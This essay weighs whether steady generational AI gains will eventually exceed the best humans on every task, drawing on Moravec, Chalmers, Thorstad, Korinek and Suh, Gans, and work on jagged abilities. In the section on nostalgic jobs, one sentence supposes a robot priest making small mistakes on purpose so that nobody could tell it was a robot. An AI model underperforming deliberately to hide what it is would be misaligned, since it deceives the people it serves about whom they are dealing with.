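# Do steady generational gains in AI eventually exceed the best humans on every task?

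## The claim and its terms

Each major release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or model generation, has tended to come closer to human performance than the one before it on a growing range of tasks. On some tasks, AI has already outperformed the people researchers compared it with. Many people extend this record into a forecast: each generation narrows the gap to humans, so some generation will exceed the best humans at everything.

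In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts that prediction as a warning about later ones in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. Simon had the date wrong, but people still dispute whether he was wrong about anything else, partly because "best humans", "everything" and "exceed" each have several meanings, and evidence that settles the question under one meaning can be irrelevant under another.

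### Moravec's rising water

The picture behind the claim comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Computer performance is water slowly flooding the landscape. By his account, the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines displaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote (the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997). At the same rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, by the late 2040s.

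Moravec's timetable rested on hardware. He estimated that a robot vision program needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times the retina's size, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, and he expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. He also argued from hardware that the water's surface is flat, because computers are universal machines and so their potential "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks". That is true of what a computer could do with the right program, but it does not follow that existing programs are equally good at every task. The image needs a level surface because a level surface that keeps rising will cover the last peak on a date that one can try to estimate, while an uneven one could rise far above the foothills and still leave some peak dry.

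### Which humans, and which tasks

Researchers compare an AI's score with a human baseline, which is a human score on the same task. The baseline may come from ordinary people, professionals or the top performer in a field, such as Magnus Carlsen in chess. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that an average, untrained person can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like problems that come without instructions. Mitchell quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on models "approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts" in several kinds of paid task. The human range, which runs from a beginner's performance to the best human's, can take a long time to cross. Moravec charted computer chess from a rating of 800 in 1956 to one above 2700, world-champion level, in 1997.

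"The best humans at everything" calls for the strictest reading, in which the best human is whoever performs best on the particular task. The best human at chess and the best at diagnosing rare diseases are different people. A model could have a wider range of skills than any living person and still lose to a specialist in every field.

Although this standard seems to move away as one approaches it, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a point in the claim's favour in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly hard to write. The best human performance reflects the limits of people, and the task itself need not stop a machine at that level.

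"Everything" is harder to pin down. The narrowest version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A wider one covers cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and Goldfeder and colleagues object that this seems to leave out physical skills such as locomotion. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". That appears to include physical jobs, but it leaves out unpaid tasks and covers only "most" of the paid work. The widest version covers every problem that a computer could in principle attempt. Goldfeder and colleagues rule this out with the No Free Lunch theorem, which is roughly the result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The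 theorem does little to weaken the claim about humans, because the tasks people can do are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. But it does mean that "every task" has to be limited to tasks that humans can do.

A list of tasks also depends on how finely one divides the work. In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (large syntheses of the medical studies on a question) in two days, a job that traditionally takes about twelve work-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Although this accounted for less than 1% of the errors, a human still had to step in. AI has therefore outperformed humans on most of the tasks if screening, data extraction and statistical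 analysis are counted separately, but it has not yet produced a Cochrane review alone.

Mitchell similarly objects to forecasts about whole jobs because a job's tasks are not independent or fixed, and the person doing it has to understand how they affect one another and adapt when they change. Mollick also describes cases where ability doesn't matter, such as when the US drug regulator requires human review of an application. Such rules limit what AI will replace but don't affect whether it is better than humans.

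### Matching, exceeding and exceeding dependably

In the last stage Moravec described, when the highest peaks are under water, machines interact "as intelligently as any human on any subject". That is parity, and on many easy tasks a model can't do better. If people count the cups in a photograph correctly every time, a model can beat them only by being faster or cheaper. For such tasks, "exceed" has to mean doing the work at least as well and being better on some other measure. Otherwise the claim is trivially false.

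Average success also differs from dependable success. Suppose an accountant gets 95 of 100 kinds of tax return right every time and the other five wrong every time, while a model gets each kind right 97% of the time. The model has the better average. But if each of them prepares twenty returns of every kind, the accountant will have a perfect record on 95 kinds and the model, if its errors are independent, on about 54 (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

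*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeated run of every variant in a family. How much the drop matters depends on the use. One success in many tries is enough for a mathematical proof that someone can check afterwards, but far from enough for bookkeeping that nobody checks.

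### One system or many

"AI" may mean a single system or all AI systems together. If it means all of them, the claim is that for every human task, some system beats the best human at it. This can come true one task at a time, through specialized systems such as chess engines and protein-structure predictors. The claim that a single system beats the best human at every task is much stronger.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones. They argue that resources are finite, so a system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks has less for each, and that training on one task can damage performance on another (negative transfer). Moravec had also noted that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one job. But these arguments compare machines with each other, while the claim compares machines with people. A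 general model that loses to a dedicated chess engine can still beat every human at chess.

The line between one system and many is blurry. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models already route each query to specialised subsets of their own parameters. A reasonable rule is to count a bundle of specialists as one system if it picks the right specialist without human help.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

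For each task on a list, the AI's lead is its score minus the best human's score. AI is *ahead on average* if its mean lead is above zero, *ahead on most tasks* if more than half of its leads are above zero, and *ahead on every task* if its smallest lead is above zero.

A model that is ahead on every task is also ahead on average and on most tasks, but it can be ahead on average without being ahead on most tasks, and the reverse. With ten tasks, a model that leads by 50 points on three and trails by 10 on seven is ahead by 8 points on average but behind on most tasks. A model that leads by 2 points on nine tasks and trails by 60 on the tenth is ahead on most tasks but behind by 4.2 points on average. An average also requires a common scale and a choice of weights, and a count of tasks depends on how finely one divides them. The claim about every task requires no weights, but it is false if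 the model fails to lead on even one task.

### Jaggedness

How far apart the three strengths lie depends on how uneven AI ability is. The usual word for this unevenness is jaggedness: measured against the human profile, a model is far above people on some tasks and far below them on others. (Researchers have begun to propose numerical measures of it.)

In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their co-authors published a field experiment with knowledge workers that described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that look about as difficult. On 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across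 it.

Karpathy's examples in *Jagged Intelligence* include models that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

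Newer models fail on different examples. The margins in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* imply that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, slightly outscored a leading rival, Claude Fable 5.2, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept only questions that three ordinary annotators had each answered correctly on their own, and they removed questions that models already handled well. GPT-6 Astra found the right answer to the counting questions within three attempts 27.5% of the time. Because the easier questions had been removed, this rate is a poor guide to how often the model miscounts in ordinary use.

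*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares people with models on another visual test. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 problems, while Claude Fable 5, a strong model on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3.5%. Three participants are a small sample, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

### Who expects what

Jaggedness alone does not settle whether a model's weakest points stay below human level. Tomas Pueyo, in a drawing that Mollick discusses, accepts that AI is jagged but thinks this will not matter, because human ability stays roughly constant while AI's frontier keeps growing, and eventually AI will exceed every human even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, according to MIT FutureTech's *New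 MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). Read literally, his claim does not extend to the best humans or to every task. Karpathy judged in 2024 that the failures he listed were "not fundamental issues", though he thought that fixing them would take more than making models bigger.

Mollick thinks AI might become extremely capable and still never quite do everything humans do. His main example is memory, since current models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do. His doubt is mild, because he also expects sudden jumps whenever developers fix a weakness that had been holding much else back. Mitchell has stronger doubts. She writes that unhumanlike failures have persisted as models improved, that benchmark scores poorly predict real-world performance, and that training on language leaves out the body, motives and active exploration through which people learn.

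Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, agrees with her about language. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system that learns only from language would never approximate human intelligence. But he, Goldfeder and their colleagues propose the goal of AI that can adapt to exceed humans "at any task humans can do". They doubt that a single general-purpose model will achieve this, especially one that works by predicting text one piece at a time.

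## Whether narrowing a gap means closing it

People who expect AI to beat the best humans at everything rarely write out the argument from past progress. In numbered steps it goes roughly like this:

1. On each task that humans can do, AI either already outperforms the best human or trails by some gap.
2. Each model generation narrows the gaps that remain.
3. A gap that keeps narrowing eventually closes, and AI then pulls ahead.
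4. So for each task, some generation will outperform the best human.
5. So some generation will outperform the best human on every task.

Whether each generation narrows every gap (step 2) is an empirical question. Even if it does, step 3 is false as stated, and step 5 does not follow from step 4 without further assumptions.

### Gaps that shrink without closing

If the best human scores 40 points more than the current model on a task and each generation gains 8 points, the gap closes after five generations. If each generation instead halves the gap, about 0.04 points remain after ten generations (40 ÷ 2¹⁰), and the gap never reaches zero.

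| Generations from now | Gap if AI gains 8 points each time | Gap if it halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 32 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | AI ahead | 0.04 |

For the first four generations, the gap that never closes is smaller than the one that does, so fast early progress is a poor sign of whether a gap will close. A short record may not be enough to tell either. Suppose researchers measure gaps of 40, 31, 25 and 19 points over four generations. A straight line fits these to within about a point, and so does a curve on which the gap shrinks by 22% each generation. Three generations later, AI would be slightly ahead if the line held, but still 9 points behind if the curve did.

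Whether the model overtakes the best human also depends on which quantity halves. Suppose the best human fails on 4% of attempts and the model on 44%, again a gap of 40 points. If the model's failure rate halves with each generation, it falls to 22%, 11%, 5.5% and 2.75%, and the model is ahead after four generations. (On workplace tasks, researchers have measured a halving of failure rates.) But if 5% of attempts depend on something the model cannot find out, its failure rate can keep falling towards 5% but never go below it. The gap then narrows with every generation but stays above 1 point.

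So one has to know whether AI's performance is heading for a level above or below the best human's. In chess that level turned out to be far above, but a program that only imitates people might well stop improving near human level.

A gap of 0.04 points would rarely matter to the model's users, and most tests couldn't detect it. The halving pattern is therefore consistent with the claim that AI will in effect catch up with the best humans, but not with the claim that AI will exceed them.

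### The slowest task sets the date

Suppose AI trails the best humans by 6, 12 and 40 points on three tasks, and gains 3, 3 and 1 points respectively with each generation. It matches the best humans on these tasks after 2, 4 and 40 generations. The average gap closes after about 8, because AI's leads of 18 and 12 points on the first two tasks then almost offset the 32 points by which it still trails on the third.

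If gᵢ is the gap on a task and rᵢ is the gain per generation, the average gap closes after Σgᵢ/Σrᵢ generations (here 58/7, or about 8.3). The last gap closes after the largest value of gᵢ/rᵢ (here 40/1, or 40 generations). The average gap can never close later than the last one, and it often closes much earlier, because the tasks on which AI improves fastest affect it most. If AI made no progress on the third task, the average gap would still close after about 9.7 generations, but AI would never be ahead on every task. Extending a line of average scores until it reaches human level therefore doesn't predict when AI will exceed the best humans on every task.

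Even if some generation of AI beats the best humans at each task, it also doesn't follow that one generation beats them at every task, just as everyone has a birthday but no single day is everyone's birthday. The conclusion does follow if the list of tasks is finite and AI keeps every lead it gains, because once it wins the slowest task it has won all the others. If the list is endless, the conclusion can fail, because the hundredth task might take 100 generations, the thousandth 1,000, and so on, leaving every generation with tasks it hasn't won. It can also fail if new models lose abilities that older ones had. Such losses matter if a single system has to win every task, but not if "AI" means all AI systems together, because developers can keep the older models running.

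Uncertainty about individual tasks also adds up. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure, for each of 100 tasks, that AI will beat the best human by some date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI wins on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tasks it is about 0.004%. To be 99% sure of all 100, the forecaster would have to be about 99.99% sure of each.

Real tasks are probably not independent. If the forecaster's only doubt is whether AI progress will stop altogether, AI will win on all 100 tasks or none, and the chance of winning on all of them is 99%. If the tasks form ten independent groups of ten, and AI wins on either all or none of the tasks in each group, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Correlation can also lower the chance of winning on every task. Suppose gains on some tasks always come at another's expense, so that AI fails on exactly one of the 100, and each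 is equally likely to be the one. AI still has a 99% chance of winning on any given task, but no chance of winning on all 100. Researchers can measure how strongly AI abilities rise together, and the answer makes a large difference to how sure anyone can be that AI will exceed the best humans on every task.

### How far out the best human is

The best of 8 billion people is far above average. If skill at a task followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, the one-in-8-billion point would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one of the mean. The formulas in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) put the top person's expected score slightly higher, at about 6.4. R-bloggers' *If wealth had anything to do with intelligence…* (2019) poses the same question for IQ. On the IQ scale, which has a mean of 100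 and a standard deviation of 15, 6.3 standard deviations above the mean is about 195.

For comparison, the top 1% begins at 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the top one in a thousand at 3.1. So on this curve, a model that has risen from average to one-in-a-thousand performance is only about halfway from the average person to the best. A study that compares AI with a handful of good professionals can leave much of the human range untested.

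I would not put much weight on the exact figure. Most people have never attempted most specialised tasks. Hardly anyone can remove an appendix, for example, and the best surgeon is the best of those who trained. If a million people have trained, then on a normal curve the best of them would be about 4.8 standard deviations above the average for trained surgeons, not above the average for everyone. Nobody has the data to check whether a curve that fits the middle of a population still fits one person in a billion.

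On a normal curve, going from a million people to 8 billion adds only about 1.6 standard deviations to the maximum. With heavier tails, the best performer could be much further out. Thayer Watkins of San José State University notes that when a distribution has infinite variance, the expected maximum is extremely sensitive to sample size. He is writing about rainfall, but if some skills or creative output had similar tails, the best people could be several times better than those who are merely excellent. On other skills, scores bunch up at the top because everyone competent gets close to 100%.

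Standard deviations among people are also a poor guide to how long a machine will take to pass the best human. They measure how much humans differ from each other, and a change in method might move a program through that whole range in one generation or not improve it at all. Still, the calculation shows why passing an average person, or even an expert, is weak evidence that AI is about to pass the best.

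### Ceilings, and tasks that require a human

On some tasks, such as counting the cups in a photograph, the best humans already perform perfectly, so AI can only match them. Another example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Plenty of people never make one, so no future generation of AI will be able to beat them.

Ceilings also bring back the trouble with halving. Against a human who never fails, a model whose failure rate starts at 40% and halves each generation would still fail about once in 2,560 attempts after ten generations. It would get ever closer to a tie without reaching one. (A short program that searches every possible game of noughts and crosses makes no mistakes at all, so the trouble is with a method that only ever removes a share of its errors. Machines in general can do better.)

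Other tasks are defined as something a person does, such as becoming the oldest person to climb Everest. A robot might climb faster and more safely, but it would not be a person. If such tasks stay on the list, the claim is false by definition, and we learn nothing about AI.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) discusses priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society may keep for humans long after machines can do it equally well or better. It calls these "nostalgic jobs", a term from earlier work by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs. The obstacle to machines doing these jobs is society's choice, and people may change their minds. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, leaving many decisions to humans might become untenable. A robot priest with more emotional intelligence than any human might do the work perfectly, or make small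 mistakes on purpose so that nobody could tell it was a robot.

Whether AI can do a priest's job depends on how the task is worded. A machine might give parishioners comfort and good advice, but if they want comfort from another human being, even a perfect robot can only deceive them about what they are getting. A list of tasks has to specify which version it includes before anyone can decide whether AI has done the task.

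### The brain as proof of possibility

None of this shows that any ordinary task will stay out of AI's reach, and there is a strong argument that none has to. People do every task with their brains and bodies, which are physical systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in an address at the University of Toronto, which gave him an honorary degree on 6 June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital one couldn't do the same things. He concluded that AI will do "not just some" of the things people can do, "but all of them."

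The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument in more careful steps. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its behaviour. If they do, there will be AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

Philosophers have disputed all three steps. Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thinking, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could build an artificial system that used the same processes, even if it was not an ordinary computer. John Searle argued that an emulated brain might not have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely through behaviour, which is also the relevant measure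 for comparing performance on a task. The objection that something nonphysical influences the brain, and that nobody can reproduce it, is harder to answer. Chalmers finds little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. One could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

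I think it is fair to grant that this is possible, but that settles little about when or how it would happen. Birds prove that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but someone who builds ever larger balloons is not on the way to building a bird. In late 2024, some months before his speech, Sutskever himself indicated that earlier scaling principles had reached their limits and that AI needed new approaches, according to The Decoder.

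The existence of the human brain also proves only that a machine could match the best humans. A perfect emulation of the best surgeon's brain, with equally good hands, would be as good a surgeon as the original. Running it on faster hardware would make it faster, and combining emulations of many experts would give a wider range of skills than any person has, but showing that a machine could do better work than the best human requires another argument.

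### Chalmers on extendible methods

Chalmers argues in three premises that AI will lead to AI+, his term for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. The first premise is that if there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it. The second is that if an extendible method produced it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method. The third is that extending it will yield AI+. The last two premises follow from the definition of an extendible method, so any real dispute is about the first.

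Not every method qualifies. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation doesn't clearly qualify either, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is not more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably does qualify, because people can improve the learning algorithm and continue the learning process. Much of what developers do between model generations reasonably fits that description.

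Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for the step to AI+. He makes all of this conditional on the absence of "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) kept the main claim that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific defeaters arise.

Someone could resist the argument by claiming that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that no easy path leads from systems like us to better ones, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops exactly at their own level. Chalmers thinks all three claims are implausible, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently brought one species of ape close to the upper limit of intelligence.

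However, being more intelligent than the most intelligent human is different from being better than the best human at every task, because the best human varies from task to task. Chalmers recognises that some people doubt whether intelligence is a single thing, so he restates his argument without relying on that assumption. This version uses a capacity G, such as programming, where systems with more G can build successors with still more, and a capacity H that people care about. G "loosely tracks" H if, for any level of H, every relevant system with enough G exceeds that level. If G loosely tracks H and keeps growing, H eventually passes any given level, including the best human's.

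If the list of tasks is finite, this would be enough to support the claim about every task, provided that G loosely tracks performance on each one. Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. He finds a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he leaves open how far cognitive capacities correlate. He suspects that enough of them will correlate to make the outcome interesting, but the claim about every task would require all of them to correlate.

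### Diminishing returns

The growth of G depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if the series continues forever, these gains compound to only about 21%. Whether diminishing returns leave AI below the best human depends on how close it is when they set in. With a 21% gain, an ability at 90% of the best human's level would reach about 109%, but one at 70% would never get past about 85%.

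The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), thinks that growth will slow, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. US drug approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so chipmakers had to spend vastly more on research to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because whoever works on a subject finds the easy discoveries first.

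He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. There are physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. He warns about extrapolation using the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model of that growth, the population becomes infinite by 2026.

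Against this, Chalmers's direct support for proportionality is weak. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

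These are good objections to the view Thorstad is attacking, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They are much weaker against the claim that AI will pass the best humans. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

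Some of Thorstad's evidence helps the claim. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Linear gains are far too slow for an intelligence explosion, but a linear gain of 8 points per generation still closes a gap of 40 points in five generations. Whether this happens on every task depends largely on whether computing power can keep growing until AI catches up on the slowest one, and Thorstad's points about money, energy and physics are reasons to doubt that it can.

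### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

Korinek and Suh approach the same question by dividing human work into small, unchanging tasks and ranking them by complexity, preferably measured by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform each task. In their model, machines at any given time can do every task below a certain complexity threshold and none above it. They assume that this threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. Whether machines ever do all the tasks then depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

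If task difficulty has a maximum, the threshold passes the hardest task after a finite time. If it has no maximum, some tasks always remain. Both simulations start with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, which has a maximum, the remaining 39% shrinks by about 2 percentage points a year and reaches zero after 20 years. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, which has none, the remainder shrinks by 1% of itself each year, so half of it is left after about 70 years and a quarter after about 140. The share of tasks left can therefore keep halving without reaching zero, just as the gap in scores on a single task can.

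Korinek and Suh based their assumption of 20 years on an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. An "aggressive" scenario uses 5 years instead. In a fourth scenario, machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains for humans, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) again treats the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the four scenarios.

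The case for a maximum is that the brain has finite computing power. If a brain can do a task, a finite amount of computation is enough, and a threshold that grows exponentially will pass any finite level. Unlike Sutskever's version, this form of the argument from the brain yields a prediction. But a machine that works differently may need a different amount of computation. Korinek and Suh mention that adding two numbers takes a simple computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of billions, and some other tasks could take more computation on a machine than in a brain. The maximum might also be so high that computing power stops growing before the threshold reaches it.

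A single scale of complexity also leaves out some of what makes AI's abilities uneven. In the model, machines take over tasks in a fixed order, and more computation is always enough to reach the next one. The model doesn't fit well with tasks where AI fails because it lacks the right data or can't remember last week's work.

"Automated" is also a weaker standard here than "better than the best human". In the basic version, a machine that can do a task is exactly as productive at it as a worker. An extension in which workers differ in skill is more relevant to the best humans. The rising threshold overtakes more and more workers, but if task complexity and the top workers' skill have no limit, an ever smaller group at the top keeps earning more.

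Even if AI never learns to do every task, it could still sharply reduce wages. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages begin to fall steeply once machines can do about 83% of tasks, and drop by about 85%.

### What would make the argument valid

The argument from past progress becomes valid with these premises:

1. The list of tasks is finite and fixed, and no task on it requires a human doer by definition.
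2. On every task on the list, the best human scores below the maximum. (Where the best human is already perfect, the conclusion has to settle for a tie.)
3. On every task where AI is not yet ahead, each generation gains at least some fixed amount on the best human. The amount may be small and may differ between tasks, but it does not shrink towards zero.
4. Later generations keep the leads that earlier ones won.
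5. Developers keep producing new generations until AI is ahead on the slowest task.

If each generation of AI improves by a fixed amount on every task on a list, some generation will outperform the best human on all of them. This premise is stronger than necessary, since AI's performance on each task only has to be heading for a level above the best human's. Either premise has to hold for every task, and AI's average performance can rise even if it gains nothing on one of them. Evidence for either premise therefore has to include the tasks on which AI has improved least.

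## Why model abilities come out uneven

AI will beat the best humans on every task only if it does so on the tasks where it improves least. Researchers have proposed several causes for its lag on those tasks, and they lead to different forecasts. If a weakness comes from too little training data, more data should remove it. If the system lacks something, such as a lasting memory, making the same kind of system bigger may not help at all.

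### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are therefore superb at seeing and walking, which feel easy, but poor at reasoning, which may be less difficult than it feels.

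In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. That is too little to specify the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, which he estimates would fill about 100 terabytes. Genes can set the brain's layout and how it learns, but each person has to learn the rest. By the age of 30, a brain has performed roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems already use more computation than that, and far more data than a person does, so Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

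Evolution should have found such algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, like perception and movement. General reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but it was under little selection pressure until human culture took off, because communicating well gives little advantage when nobody else can.

Where evolution has selected strongly for a skill, almost everyone performs close to the same high level. A wide gap between the typical person and the best one, given equal training, suggests that selection for the skill has been weak. A brilliant mathematician may therefore be many times more productive than an average one and still be far below what is possible, while an ordinary plumber's hand-eye coordination may be close to the limit. For this reason, Erdil expects AI to automate tasks with wide gaps first. In December 2024 he listed mathematical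 reasoning and software engineering among the early tasks, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons among the late ones. He called this account speculative, but it has held up fairly well so far.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Judging the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both. There are endless tasks of both kinds, but AI researchers find them uninteresting and mostly ignore them. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, so they would fit the paradox even if tasks in general did not.

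Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Programs reason well in closed domains such as chess, but open-ended reasoning in law or science needs common sense, which may depend on the same evolutionarily old brain systems as perception. Coey (2026) raises a different problem in *On Jaggedness*, which is that AI has steadily caught up with or passed people at face recognition, language, and understanding other people's thoughts, all of which were useful to our ancestors.

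Even if the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox is right, it implies only a delay, because more data and computation can make up for worse algorithms. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors and object recognition improved sharply. On this account, abilities become more even over time, with perception and movement catching up last.

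### Gaps in the training data

A language model learns from the text and images its developers collect, which cover some tasks much better than others. Millions of people have posted working code online, but hardly anyone writes down how to calm an angry supplier. According to second-hand notes on his remarks, Karpathy attributes much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data. The anecdote is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, an improvement that seemed to come from scale came mostly from the choice to add data.

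In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models uneven coverage mathematically. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and these numbers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which answers tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI has learned the exact answers at randomly scattered points, on average λ per unit of length. It estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next, which is the best guess it can make.

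If a task lies between two known points, at distance *a* from one and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). In a gap of length 4, this error is 1 in the middle, 0.75 a quarter of the way along and zero at the ends. Two tasks that look alike to a user can therefore have very different error rates, depending on where the known points lie.

Gaps have an average length of 1/λ, but a user's random task usually falls in a longer one, because long gaps cover more of the line. Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. In the model, this effect doubles the average error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ).

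In Gans's main result, a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt such a system only if *q*, which measures how much error the user can tolerate, is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can tell where the AI is reliable gains from using it even below that threshold, by avoiding the wide gaps.

Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ, which adds known points, and proves that this never increases the error on any task. Gans also proves that the spread of gap lengths relative to their average stays the same. If engineers double the number of pylons under the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones still make up 80% of the bridge's length.

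So unevenness persists in relative terms, but this doesn't keep the AI below the best human. If a stretch of the line has 1,000 gaps, the longest will typically be about 7.5 times the average. With a million gaps on the same stretch, the longest will be about 14 times the average, but the average will be a thousand times shorter, so the longest will have shrunk about 500-fold. If the best human's error on each task stays above a fixed level, the AI will eventually be ahead on the whole stretch.

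Progress on a single task is less regular. When the number of known points doubles, each of the two points nearest to a given task is equally likely to be old or new. The chance that both are old is one in four, and in that case the error doesn't change. If a task doesn't improve from one generation to the next, the reason may just be chance.

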